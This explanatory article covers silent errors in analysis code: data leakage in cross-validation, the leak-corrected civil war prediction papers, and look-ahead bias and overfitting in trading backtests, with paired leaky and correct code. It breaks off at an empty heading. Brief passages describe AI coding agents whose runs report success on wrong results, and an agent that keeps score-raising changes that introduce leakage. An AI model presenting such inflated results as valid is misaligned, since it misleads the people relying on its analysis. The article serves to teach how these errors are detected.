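# Silent methodological errors in AI-written analysis code and how reviewers miss them

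## What a silent methodological error is

A silent methodological error is a mistake in a data analysis that makes the result wrong even though the code runs and the output looks plausible. Programmers are more used to loud failures, such as a crash or a missing result, which stop the work until somebody fixes them. A silent error doesn't interrupt the work, so the wrong number may end up in a journal article or a trading strategy.

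The distinction matters more now that AI systems write so much analysis code. A chatbot writes code for a person to run, but an agent also runs the code, reads the output and revises, often many times before a person looks. This loop removes loud failures well because each error message gives the agent something to correct, but a silent error produces no message. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to place two top-five rankings side by side. It merged the tables without specifying which rows matched, so the software paired every row of one with every row of the other and returned a tidy table of 25 rows. In another case from the paper, joining two tables dropped a whole year of data, and the run still counted as a success.

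Counting the rows is enough to catch the first of these mistakes, but others take far more work to find. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) tested language models on preparing data from a survey that follows the same people over time. The weakest model's scripts ran without warnings and produced variables that looked well formed. The researchers found the errors only by comparing the data cell by cell with a correct version, which usually doesn't exist outside a benchmark. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) tested agents on reproducing figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Some runs that finished without errors had used the wrong filter or unit, and the paper describes successful execution as "an unreliable proxy for statistical validity".

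In all these examples the table itself is wrong. A methodological error can also invalidate the conclusion when every value in the table is correct, for example if the analyst tests a model in a way that gives it access to the answers.

### Training, validation and test data

A predictive model is a rule for guessing something unknown, called the label, from known quantities, called features or predictors. For example, a model might guess whether a patient has cancer from the activity of the patient's genes. An automated fitting procedure searches for a rule that reproduces the known labels in a set of past cases.

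A flexible rule can reproduce those labels by memorising them, along with chance patterns in the sample that will not recur. Practitioners call this overfitting, and it makes a good score on the cases used for fitting poor evidence of how well the rule will do on new ones. Analysts therefore fit models on training data, choose among them on validation data, and measure the chosen model once on separate test data. Validation and test data often pass through the same scoring function and look alike in code, but the difference still matters. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) explains that once a score has guided a decision, the data used to compute it have influenced the model, so those data cannot give an independent measurement of the model's performance.

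Suppose an analyst scores twenty equally good models on the same test data and reports the best score. Because the models are equally good, the top scorer is just the luckiest. If the errors in the twenty scores are independent, the best score overstates that model's quality by nearly two standard errors on average. This overstatement from trying many analyses and reporting the best is called selection bias.

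Splitting a few dozen cases three ways leaves few in each part. Cross-validation instead uses every case for both fitting and testing. In the procedure described in Stanford's course notes *K-fold cross-validation*, the analyst divides the data into K parts, called folds, fits the model on all but one fold, and measures its error on the fold left out. After doing this once for each fold, the analyst averages the K errors. With 50 cases and five folds, the analyst fits on 40 cases and tests on 10, five times. The average is a fair estimate of performance on new cases only if the left-out fold had no influence on the model tested on it.

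### Leakage and look-ahead bias

Leakage breaches that condition. It means building or choosing a model with information that would not be available when the model is used, and it inflates the model's measured performance. *Common pitfalls*, a page in the manual of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, limits a model to information available by prediction time, when somebody must make the forecast.

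The manual also describes a milder way to break the rule than copying test cases into the training data. Analysts often rescale a feature by dividing it by its average. If they take that average over the whole dataset, every training value depends slightly on the test cases, which should play no part in training. The manual therefore advises splitting the data before doing anything else and never calling `fit`, the command that learns from data, on the test data.

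Look-ahead bias is leakage in time, where a decision dated today uses data that became available later. Ordinary cross-validation can cause it. *Common Pitfalls and Best Practices*, the guide to the Python time-series package temporalcv, warns that shuffling the cases before dividing them into folds mixes future observations into the training data, so a model may "forecast" March after training on April. Revised figures can also cause it. If a statistical office publishes a growth rate in May and corrects it in September, an analysis that uses the corrected rate for a decision dated in May relies on something nobody knew at the time. Point-in-time data are meant to prevent this by recording the figures as they stood on a given date. Traders need them for a backtest, which simulates how a trading strategy would have performed on past data.

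### A model that predicts noise

Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman give the classic demonstration of leakage in their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (second edition, 2009). Their example has 50 cases, split equally between two classes, and 5,000 predictors made of random numbers unrelated to the classes, so any classifier will be wrong 50 percent of the time on new cases.

Because 5,000 columns are a lot for 50 cases, the analyst first keeps only the 100 that correlate best with the labels. The analyst then cross-validates a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training case. The procedure looks routine. Over 50 simulations, the textbook's average cross-validated error was 3 percent.

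In Python, the set-up takes a few lines:

```python
import numpy as np
from sklearn.feature_selection import SelectKBest
from sklearn.model_selection import StratifiedKFold
from sklearn.neighbors import KNeighborsClassifier

rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
X = rng.standard_normal((50, 5000))   # 50 cases, 5,000 columns of noise
y = rng.permutation([0, 1] * 25)      # two classes of 25, unrelated to X
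folds = list(StratifiedKFold(5).split(X, y))
model = KNeighborsClassifier(n_neighbors=1)

def screen(X, y):                     # find the 100 columns that best track y
    return SelectKBest(k=100).fit(X, y).get_support()
```

The wrong version screens first and cross-validates afterwards:

```python
scores = []
keep = screen(X, y)                   # all 50 cases
for train, test in folds:
    model.fit(X[train][:, keep], y[train])
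    scores.append(model.score(X[test][:, keep], y[test]))
print("error:", 1 - np.mean(scores))
```

The right version has the same lines, with one of them inside the loop:

```python
scores = []
for train, test in folds:
    keep = screen(X[train], y[train]) # the 40 training cases only
    model.fit(X[train][:, keep], y[train])
    scores.append(model.score(X[test][:, keep], y[test]))
print("error:", 1 - np.mean(scores))
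```

The line's arguments also change when it moves into the loop. If the call were still `screen(X, y)`, the leak would remain.

Some arithmetic shows where the 3 percent comes from. Any column of noise will correlate a little with the labels by chance, and over 50 cases the typical size of that correlation is about 1/√50, or 0.14. Among 5,000 columns, the 100 with the strongest correlations (the top 2 percent) reach roughly 0.3 or more. In each of those columns, the averages of the two classes lie more than half a standard deviation apart. One such column would make a weak classifier, but a hundred together separate the classes almost perfectly. They also separate the left-out cases, because those cases were used to choose the columns. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman checked this in ten cases picked at random and found that the 100 screened predictors had an average correlation with the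 labels of about 0.28, where screening without those cases would give about zero.

Screening inside the loop removes the effect. The 100 columns that look best in the 40 training cases have no particular relation to the 10 held-out cases, so the expected error returns to 50 percent, though with so few cases a single run can be off by several points in either direction. The Stanford notes work through a variant with 200 people and 1,000 genes, where the estimate is close to 50 percent when genes are selected within each fold. Their rule is that every step that uses the data has to go through cross-validation.

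The leak also occurs with a single split, so cross-validation is not its cause. In scikit-learn's example, which has 200 cases and 10,000 random features, keeping the best 25 features before the split gives an accuracy of 0.76 on pure noise, while splitting first gives 0.5. The manual recommends a Pipeline, an object that bundles the screening and the model so that the library repeats both in every fold. Cross-validating the Pipeline gives an accuracy of 0.43, slightly below chance, as can happen on noise even without a leak.

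The textbook makes an exception to the rule for screening that ignores the labels, such as keeping the columns with the highest variance, which may come before cross-validation. *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing* (2019) questions whether even this is safe. A column's variance over all 50 cases depends partly on the test cases. There is no such disagreement about screening that uses the labels.

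### Why the usual checks pass

The wrong version runs without a warning and prints one number between 0 and 1, as expected. Unit tests, which run a single function on a small input and compare the output with a known answer, would also pass, because `screen` returns the 100 best columns for whatever rows it receives, and the functions that split and score the data work as documented. The mistake is in the order in which these functions run, which tests of individual functions don't check.

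Andrej Karpathy's 2019 essay *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* describes how silent errors arise in neural network training. Misconfigured code usually raises an exception, for example when a function that requires a number receives text, or when two lists differ in length. Training code can avoid all such errors and still be put together incorrectly, and Karpathy calls these mistakes "very tricky to unit test". In one of the essay's examples, a model is meant to predict the next item in a sequence, but an off-by-one bug includes that item in its input.

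Inspecting the data after the screening won't reveal the leak either. A record of provenance, showing which source each data value came from and when it became available, would help, but ordinary analysis code doesn't keep one. Roth (2026) points out in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* that scikit-learn returns plain arrays of numbers, with nothing to stop a user from scoring on the test data repeatedly. The array of 100 screened columns likewise looks the same whether the columns were chosen using 40 cases or 50. Shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole analysis from the screening onwards could expose the problem, if someone thought to do it. A correct analysis should then give an error near 50 percent, while the flawed one would again report a few percent.

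Repeating the analysis does not guard against these errors either. The textbook's 3 percent is an average over 50 simulations, and rerunning them with new random noise gives much the same answer. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) also compared the faulty patches that coding agents wrote in five attempts at the same bug and found them nearly identical, because the agent misread the problem in the same way each time. In such cases, agreement between runs is evidence of a consistent misreading. Adding an AI reviewer may not be enough. In automated repair of security flaws, *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) found that tests and a language model's review together still missed silent failures.

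### Why a good score gets less scrutiny

Some silent errors make a model look worse than it is. In another example from scikit-learn, the analyst rescales the training data but forgets to rescale the test data. Python raises no exception here either, but the mean squared error is 62.80, against 0.90 for the correct code. An analyst who gets a result that bad will look for a bug, whereas leakage moves the result towards what the analyst was hoping for.

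*10.5 A Case Study*, from an online book on preparing data for models, describes a researcher who had 75 samples from each of two classes and about 10,000 predictors, and wanted an accuracy of at least 80 percent. The best cross-validated accuracy was just under 60 percent. According to *10.6 A case study*, a set of reading notes on the same project, the researcher tried other methods, which did worse, then ran a t-test on every predictor and kept the 300 most significant. The notes list this under "Incorrectly combining feature selection and resampling", which is the mistake in the noise example. The score of just under 60 percent was sound, but the researcher kept reworking the analysis because it missed the goal. A first score of 85 percent would have met the goal and left no obvious reason to continue.

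This is one case, not a measurement of how analysts behave, but the reasoning is fairly general. People debug when a result disagrees with what they expect, and they expect their improvements to work. Experienced analysts do distrust an error as low as 3 percent on a hard problem, but a leak that improves the result by two or three points looks like a week's normal progress.

An agent told to improve a score can make the same errors without hoping for a particular result. It tries a change, keeps it if the score rises and drops it otherwise. Leakage tends to raise the score, so the agent tends to keep changes that introduce it and drop changes that repair it. Roth argues that leaky code may also turn up in the first draft, because most of the example code language models learn from evaluates on the test data, which makes the program shorter. The argument is plausible, but Roth gives no measurements,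 and experiments are needed to show how often agents actually write such code.

### How often, how visible, how large

People discussing these errors can easily confuse how often analysts or agents make them, how often a reviewer finds them, and how much they change the result. Each quantity needs its own kind of evidence.

Researchers estimate how often an error occurs by examining real analyses, so they count only the errors they can find. Measuring how well reviewers find errors requires material whose errors are known beforehand, so experimenters use seeded errors, which they deliberately place in code or a study design. Recall is the share of real errors that a reviewer or tool finds. It means little by itself, because a reviewer who objects to everything finds every error. A good experiment therefore also includes clean controls, which are correct items matched to the flawed ones, and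 reports the false positive rate, which is the share of correct items that the reviewer flags as wrong.

Measuring an error's effect on the result requires running the analysis twice, with the error and without it, and the effects vary widely. In the noise example, the leak adds 47 percentage points. Roth reports much smaller effects from a companion study of 2,047 datasets, measured in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). Rescaling the features before splitting the data, the leak that manuals warn about most, changed the AUC by at most 0.005. Choosing the best model by repeatedly looking at the test data added 0.040, which can be enough to put a mediocre model above a threshold for use. Yang and colleagues likewise note that preprocessing training and test data together often makes little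 difference, because the two usually have similar distributions, but can make a very large one. Counting leaky analyses therefore cannot show how many of their conclusions are wrong.

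## Civil war prediction and the survey of leakage in published science

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, corrected leaks in published research on predicting civil war to test whether the findings still held. Several papers in that field had reported that complex machine-learning models were far more accurate than logistic regression. Logistic regression is a decades-old method that adds up weighted predictors, such as a country's income and population, and converts the total into a probability. The complex models included random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases using a series of yes-or-no questions about the predictors.

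The search returned 124 papers published between January 2016 and May 2021. Fifteen focused on predicting civil war and tested their models on held-out data, and twelve of those shared their complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed the code of all twelve and found leakage in four. These four were the only ones that claimed complex models beat logistic regression. All four appeared in top-ten journals of political science and international relations.

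### The four errors

David Muchlinski and three co-authors published the earliest of the four in the journal *Political Analysis* in 2016. They trained their models on data up to 2000 and tested them on later years. More than 95 percent of the values in the test data were missing, which the article did not mention, and 70 of the 90 predictors had no values there at all. Analysts often fill such gaps with estimates, a step called imputation. Muchlinski's team imputed the training and test data together with an R function called `rfImpute`. Reduced to one line, the error looks like this:

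```r
filled <- rfImpute(onset ~ ., data = rbind(train, test))
```

Here `rbind` stacks the two tables, and the `onset` column records whether a civil war began. The function uses `onset` to fill in missing values, even in the test rows, where `onset` is the answer the models are supposed to predict. Gaps in a test row marked as peaceful were therefore filled with values typical of peaceful rows in the training data. Kapoor and Narayanan plotted one important predictor, agricultural exports as a share of the economy. Its original values for war and peace overlapped considerably, but the imputed values separated completely.

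The leak also inflated some models' scores more than others, which distorted the comparison between them. The imputed values for peaceful rows clustered in a narrow band, which a decision tree can isolate with two cutoffs. Logistic regression gives each predictor a single weight, so its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as the predictor increases.

Kapoor and Narayanan demonstrated the effect with simulated data. They generated 1,000 cases with a war and 1,000 without, and one predictor that averaged one standard deviation higher in the war cases. The best possible rule for such data is right about 69 percent of the time. With 95 percent of the predictor's values deleted, the best possible accuracy drops to about 51 percent, because the rule can only guess in most cases. But when they imputed the missing values in the training and test data together, the measured accuracy rose as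 they deleted more values.

Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) repeated the leak by reusing the training file that Muchlinski's team had released. Missing values in that file had already been imputed before they split it into their own training and test data. About 17 percent of all values in the file were imputed, and about half of those for agricultural exports.

Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019) made a different mistake when predicting civil war in a paper on forecasting Supreme Court decisions. Their predictors included columns from other datasets that recorded whether a civil war had begun or was under way. Another column gave the war's estimated duration and was blank unless a war had begun.

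The table gives the best score of each kind of model before and after correction. The first three rows show AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance, and the last row shows the share of correct predictions.

| Paper | Logistic regression, reported | Logistic regression, corrected | Complex model, reported | Complex model, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and co-authors | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
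| Colaresi and Mahmood | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Wang | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Kaufman, Kraft and Sen | 0.987 | 0.972 | 0.990 | 0.974 |

After correction, the complex model performed worse than logistic regression in the first two papers. In Wang's paper, its lead shrank from 0.14 to 0.01, then disappeared when Kapoor and Narayanan trained on the earlier years and tested on the later ones. The models in the last row still score highly, but they predicted whether a war was under way in a given year, and a country at war one year is usually at war the next. Repeating the previous year's outcome is right 97.5 percent of the time, and none of the corrected models beat that. The original paper had compared its models with a rule that always predicts peace, which is right 86.1 percent of the time.

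The corrected figures are better evidence about the comparison between models than about how predictable civil war is. `rfImpute` cannot fill a column that has no values, so Kapoor and Narayanan used another imputation method for the 2016 paper, and they do not endorse testing on data that are 95 percent empty. Those test data also contained only 19 outbreaks of war, so the reported lead of 0.04 would have been weak evidence even without the leak. Nine of the twelve papers reported no significance test or margin of error when comparing models. One of the papers without leakage, by Blair and Sambanis (2020), reported an AUC of 0.85 from a test with 11 outbreaks, and the re-analysis gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95.

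The correction may be incomplete for Colaresi and Mahmood and for Wang. For these papers, the re-analysis imputed the test data separately but again used `rfImpute`, which needs the outcome of every row, so the test labels could still influence the imputed values. Any remaining inflation would probably favour the complex models, so removing it would be unlikely to restore their claimed advantage.

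### What the reviewers had in front of them

Muchlinski's article received far more scrutiny than most. A referee asked for the test on later years, and the journal checked the replication files in 2015, but neither caught the imputation error. Some years after publication, Neunhoeffer and Sternberg also missed it, but they found another fault, which they described in *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong and What to Do About it*. The posted code drew 737 predictions at random from those made for the training data and compared them with the outcomes of unrelated test cases. They noticed this only when they read the article and the code side by side.

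The journal's in-house replicator, Heuberger, then went through the code step by step. *Insufficiencies in Data Material* (Heuberger 2019) reaches the same conclusion about the random predictions and notes that the script loads files with missing values already filled in, but does not discuss how the authors filled them in.

In *Seeing the Forest through the Trees* (2019), Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues replied that a team member had posted the wrong code and later lost parts of the original. They rebuilt the analysis, got similar results and stood by their findings, citing papers by Wang and by Colaresi and Mahmood as support. Both papers used the file with the leak, so their agreement added no independent evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan worked from the rebuilt code and found that it still imputed the training and test data together.

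The team never released the script that imputed missing values in the training file, so reading the code more carefully would not have settled everything. Other researchers had only the finished table, in which imputed values look the same as measured ones.

Referees usually have even less to go on. Journals often don't require authors to disclose code or data during review. In the peer-reviewed version of their paper, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan add that finding errors in code takes more time than current review practices allow. A methods section may state that the authors imputed missing values with a random forest, which would be true whether the analysis was correct or leaky. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that nobody could have caught any of the four errors by reading the articles.

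Some leaks do show in a paper's text, and a referee can ask about them without seeing any code. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws* (Varga, 2026) examines a paper on recognising gestures in drone video that reported about 99 percent accuracy. According to that paper, the samples came from six people, and 90 percent of the samples were used for training. If the researchers split the samples at random, as Varga thinks likely, the same people appear in both the training and test data, and the model may have learned their build and habits.

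A very high score is also a reason for suspicion. In a later essay, *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an AUC well over 0.9 for predicting the outbreak of civil war should have sounded impossible. A journal's prestige doesn't seem to help much in catching leakage. A leak in a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* was discovered only after the paper had more than 600 citations, according to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*.

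### Eight types of leakage

Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types under three headings. The code examples here use scikit-learn, where `X` holds the predictors and `y` the labels.

| Heading | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data not cleanly separated | No test data | `model.fit(X, y).score(X, y)` |
| | Joint preprocessing | `X = SimpleImputer().fit_transform(X)` before the split |
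| | Joint feature selection | `X = SelectKBest(k=100).fit_transform(X, y)` before the split |
| | Duplicates | the same X-ray, saved under two file names, in both parts |
| Illegitimate features | Features the model should not have, such as a proxy for the outcome | use of blood-pressure drugs as a predictor of high blood pressure |
| Test data that do not match the claim | Temporal leakage | `KFold(5, shuffle=True)` on yearly records |
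| | Dependent samples | tissue images from one patient in both parts |
| | Sampling bias | a test of autism diagnosis without the borderline cases |

A reader of the full code can usually recognise types of leakage that involve the order of commands, such as preprocessing the training and test data together. Illegitimate features are harder to recognise because judging them takes knowledge of the subject. For example, the use of blood-pressure drugs is an illegitimate feature in a model that predicts who has high blood pressure, but it could be a good predictor of stroke. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore don't divide this category into subtypes, and they ask researchers to justify their choice of features.

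For the last three types, whether a split is right depends on the claim. A hospital that wants to classify new images from its existing patients can test on images from those patients. The claim in the study behind the tissue example was about predicting gene mutations in new patients, which such a test cannot support.

Kapoor and Narayanan count sampling bias as leakage, though they acknowledge that earlier work did not. A researcher who drops borderline cases, for example, makes the test easier but passes no test information to the model. Kapoor and Narayanan include sampling bias because it also produces spurious correlations and inflated scores. Their counts therefore cover somewhat more than they would under the narrower definition.

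### The list of affected papers

Kapoor and Narayanan compiled their survey from other people's reviews. They looked for publications that had reported errors in the machine-learning research of a particular field, and added up the papers affected. They describe the total as a lower bound because fields use different names for the same mistakes, which made a systematic search impractical.

That total depends on how one counts. The 2022 preprint listed 329 papers from 20 reviews, and the 2023 article listed 294 from 22. The number fell because the preprint listed all 62 papers in a radiology review and all 30 in a computer security review as affected, while Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, the online version of the list, has 16 and 22. Its May 2024 update reached 648 papers from 41 reviews in 30 fields, and Roth still cited that number in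 May 2026. A Princeton news article by Lyon (2024) refers to thousands of erroneous papers, far more than the list documents.

Twenty of the 41 reviews on the list also give the number of papers examined. Together, they found problems in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55 percent. The share ranges from 18 of 122 in a neuroimaging review to all 17 in a review of satellite imaging. One review of legal research found problems in 156 of 171 papers, and those 156 make up almost a quarter of the affected papers on the entire list. Without that review, the combined share is 48 percent.

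The share of all machine-learning papers with leakage could be higher or lower than 55 percent. The list includes only reviews that found errors, so the calculation leaves out any that found none. Seven of the 41 entries each concern a single flawed paper and so give no rate. However, most reviewers read only the articles, and would have missed errors like those in the civil war papers. Most of the fields are medical, and *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* suggests that this is because medicine checks its published work more. The list does establish that leakage is common in many of the places where people have looked. In 11 of the 20 reviews with a known total, it affected more than half of the papers. Estimating a rate for science as a whole would require a random sample of papers and access to their code.

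Not every paper on the list reached a wrong conclusion. According to Princeton University's page, a failure of this kind means that the evidence for a claim is insufficient or that the claim holds more narrowly than stated. The civil war re-analysis corrected the errors and checked whether the claims still held, but most of the reviews behind the list did not.

### Model info sheets

As a remedy, Kapoor and Narayanan propose that authors attach a model info sheet to their papers. On this form, authors answer 21 questions to argue that they kept training and test data apart at every step, that each feature is legitimate, and that the test data match the paper's claim. In the preprint's numbering, questions 12 and 13 cover preprocessing and would apply to the joint imputation. Question 21 covers the choice of features, so Kaufman, Kraft and Sen would have had to justify using columns that record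 civil wars.

Kapoor and Narayanan tried the form on the four civil war papers and report that it would have detected every leak, but they already knew what the errors were. Their test shows that the questions cover these mistakes, but not how the original authors would have answered. Researchers who know that joint imputation is a mistake are unlikely to do it, and those who don't know may sincerely answer that they kept the training and test data separate, since they did test on later years. Wang, as well as Colaresi and Mahmood, would have had to answer questions about an imputation that someone else had done with an unpublished script.

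The form's weakness is that authors fill it in themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data, that wrong answers may falsely reassure referees, and that authors and referees can miss a subtle leak when neither know machine learning well. But they argue that a precise statement is easier to challenge than an omission. This seems right, but they report no trial comparing papers written with and without the form.

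They also recommend that an independent party keep a secret test dataset and score everyone's models on it, which would reduce the reliance on researchers' word. Researchers could not then use the test labels to impute missing values or select features. This might not have prevented the error by Kaufman, Kraft and Sen, because a secret dataset with the same columns would still include the variables that reveal the outcome.

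In 2024 Kapoor, Narayanan and 17 other researchers published REFORMS, a broader checklist whose 32 items cover eight kinds of problem, including leakage. Roth doubts that such documents can work, and points out that results affected by leakage kept being published despite guides and checklists. This shows that the guides and checklists have not been sufficient, but it doesn't show how much leakage there would have been without them.

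### Whether AI assistants inherit the habit

Roth argues that language models learned to write leaky code from human examples. Kapoor and Narayanan's survey does not test this argument, so it remains a conjecture. The 648 papers are weak support for it because they are scientific articles, often without public code. Public notebooks are probably closer to what the models learned from, and programs can detect some of the leaks in them. But even a high rate of leakage in notebooks would show only that the models had plenty of bad examples, and they have also had textbooks and manuals that warn against the same mistakes. A direct test would be to train similar models on code with and without leaks and compare the analyses they write.

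## Why trading backtests overstate returns

Staff at Quantopian, a website where people wrote trading algorithms and tested them on past prices, compared the backtests of 888 of those algorithms with at least six months of later results for each. They found almost no relation between the two. A strategy's Sharpe ratio in the backtest explained less than 2.5 percent of the variation in later performance (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016, *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*).

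The Sharpe ratio is a common measure of return relative to risk. It is a strategy's average return above that of a risk-free asset, such as a government note, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. Analysts usually quote it per year, so they multiply a ratio calculated from daily returns by the square root of 252, roughly the number of trading days in a year. A strategy that earns an average of 0.05 percent a day above the risk-free rate, with a standard deviation of 1 percent, has an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.8.

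Noise explains part of the weak relation. Over six months, a measured annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4, so chance would have changed the ranking even if every backtest had been sound. The gap between backtest and later performance was larger for strategies that their developers had backtested more often, which is better evidence of overfitting than the weak relation. Professionals have the same problem. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* summarises a study of 215 strategies that global investment banks developed and promoted. The strategies' Sharpe ratios fell by a median of 73 percent between the backtest and live trading.

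In the forum discussion of the Quantopian paper, the winner of the site's first contest described getting a good backtest by searching the web for lists such as "best performing stocks of 2013" and building a strategy from those stocks. The strategy did very well during the one-month contest and then failed. The winner used future information deliberately, but a small mistake in the code or data can also let it into a backtest.

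### How future information gets into a backtest

The simplest mistake is to line up signals and returns incorrectly. Consider a rule that buys a stock if it rose over the past 20 days and sells it short, betting on a fall, if it fell:

```python
ret = close.pct_change()                 # today's close against yesterday's
signal = np.sign(ret.rolling(20).sum())  # +1 after a rise over 20 days, -1 after a fall

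leaky = signal * ret                     # today's return helps choose today's position
lagged = signal.shift(1) * ret           # yesterday's signal, today's return
```

If prices follow a random walk with no trend, no rule can earn anything on average, so the lagged version has an expected return of zero. The leaky version, however, has an annual Sharpe ratio of about 2.9. Today's return is one of the 20 that determine the signal, so its correlation with their total is 1/√20, or about 0.22. This produces an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations a day. Writing `shift(-1)` instead of `shift(1)` has the same effect, because tomorrow's 20-day total also includes today's return.

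The lagged version still has a problem. It counts the return from yesterday's close, so it assumes that the trader bought at the very price the rule needed to compute its signal. By the time anyone knows the closing price, the chance to trade at it has usually gone. A safer version trades at the next morning's opening price:

```python
fill = open_.shift(-1) / open_ - 1       # from today's open to tomorrow's
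traded = signal.shift(1) * fill
```

The negative shift is correct here because it measures the outcome of a trade and plays no part in choosing it.

Backtests often match headlines to prices by calendar date. A headline from 16:05 is then paired with the 16:00 closing price, so the simulated trader buys before the news is out. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, measured the effect on a rule that buys a stock for a day after good earnings news and sells it short after bad news. On data from 2026, the rule earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percent) per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 6.7 when Wang used publication times and traded at the next open. The difference came from 178 headlines that appeared after the close. Trading on those headlines earned 103.0 basis points per trade when they were matched by date and lost 8.3 when they were matched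 by publication time.

Company accounts also have more than one date. Suppose a firm's financial year ends on 31 December 2024, it publishes its accounts on 20 February 2025, and it corrects the profit figure in August. For a simulated trade on 15 January, the first of these lines would use the accounts five weeks early:

```python
known = accounts[accounts.period_end <= day]   # wrong: the year is over, but the figures are not out
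known = accounts[accounts.published <= day]    # right, if every revision has its own row
```

The second line works only with point-in-time data. If the provider has overwritten the February figure with the August correction, even correct code will use the wrong profit for a trade dated March.

The choice of stocks can also leak future information into a backtest. An analyst who tests a strategy on today's members of an index leaves out firms that went bankrupt or left the exchange, and includes firms that joined because they had done well. Traders call this survivorship bias. In code, the mistake may be as small as writing `members(today)` instead of `members(day)`. Wang's benchmark uses 56 companies that are large today. An equal investment in each would have returned 40.1 percent in 2020, against 17.2 percent for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. In 2026, when the list reflected little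 hindsight, the same stocks returned 11.4 percent and the fund 12.1 percent. Wang reports this bias and therefore compares the agents' decisions with random picks from the same list.

### Purging, embargo and walk-forward testing

A model that predicts returns over several weeks can leak even when every signal has the right date. Suppose the label is the return over the next 20 trading days:

```python
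label = close.shift(-20) / close - 1
```

If the test period starts on 1 April, the label of a training case from 20 March depends on prices until the middle of April. The model therefore learns from some of the returns that the analyst will test it on. Purging removes every training case whose label overlaps in time with a test label.

Cross-validation also trains on data from after the test period. If the test cases run from April to June, the last test labels extend to late July, and purging removes the training cases up to that point. A training case from 1 August remains, but its 20-day signal contains July returns that are also part of the test labels. An embargo prevents this by dropping the training cases that immediately follow the purged ones.

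Walk-forward testing avoids training on later data. The analyst might fit the model on 2015 to 2019 and test it on 2020, then fit it on 2015 to 2020 and test it on 2021. This needs no embargo, but the analyst must still purge rows at the end of each training period whose labels overlap the test period. In scikit-learn, `TimeSeriesSplit(n_splits=5, gap=20)` leaves a gap of 20 rows before each test period. That is enough for the 20-day label if the data has one row per day, but 500 stocks produce 500 rows per day, so the same setting removes less than one day of data, and the code gives no warning.

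None of these methods limits how often the analyst may run the test. In the forum discussion, Wiecki advised Quantopian's users to run fewer backtests, set aside the most recent six months, and test on them once at the end. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, doubt that holding out data is enough. The data are often public, so the researcher has probably used them already, and an experienced researcher knows how markets moved in the period. Their main objection is that such a test doesn't account for how many strategies the researcher tried before choosing one.

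### The best of many worthless strategies

Quantopian's *9 Mistakes Quants Make That Cause Backtests to Lie* quotes Dimitris Melas, head of research at the index company MSCI, as saying "I've never seen a bad backtest". The reason is selection bias. One can use probability theory to estimate how good the best of many backtests will look by luck alone.

Suppose a researcher tests N independent strategies, all of them worthless, so that every true Sharpe ratio is zero. Over y years of data, each measured ratio is roughly normally distributed with mean zero and standard error 1/√y.

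Let Z be the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so that a draw stays below Z(0.9) with a probability of 90 percent. A draw exceeds Z(1 − 1/N) with probability 1/N, so on average one of the N draws lies above that level. The expected maximum is somewhat higher. Moving up from Z(1 − 1/N) to Z(1 − 1/(Ne)), where e is about 2.718, divides the chance of exceeding the level by e. The upper tail of the normal distribution shrinks almost exponentially over this short distance, and for an exponential tail the maximum lies on average 0.577 of the way along the step. This number is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, γ. The expected best result, in standard errors, is therefore about

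```text
(1 − γ) Z(1 − 1/N) + γ Z(1 − 1/(Ne))
```

For N = 10, the two levels are 1.28 and 1.79, and the formula gives 1.57. With one year of data the standard error is 1, so this is also the expected Sharpe ratio of the best strategy. Longer backtests reduce it:

| Worthless strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 1 year of data | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
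| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 |

Much of the inflation comes from the first few trials, since going from 10 strategies to 1,000 only doubles the best one's expected Sharpe ratio. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) rearrange the formula to calculate how much data a search requires. With two years of data, the best of seven independent trials has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1, and with five years it takes 45 trials to reach that ratio.

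They also ran a search on about four years of daily prices that they had generated as a random walk. The trading rule had four settings: the day of the month to trade, how long to hold, the loss at which to exit, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of the 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A test that did not account for the search put the probability that the true ratio was below zero at less than 1 percent.

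For 8,800 independent strategies, the formula predicts a best ratio of about 1.9, and for roughly 100 it predicts 1.27. The comparison is rough because it uses a single simulation, but a result below the prediction for 8,800 makes sense because many of the strategies overlap. A rule that buys on the eleventh trading day and holds for four days makes nearly the same trades as one that holds for five, so testing the second adds little chance of a lucky result. N in the formula must be the number of effectively independent trials, which can be far smaller than the number of runs.

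### The deflated Sharpe ratio

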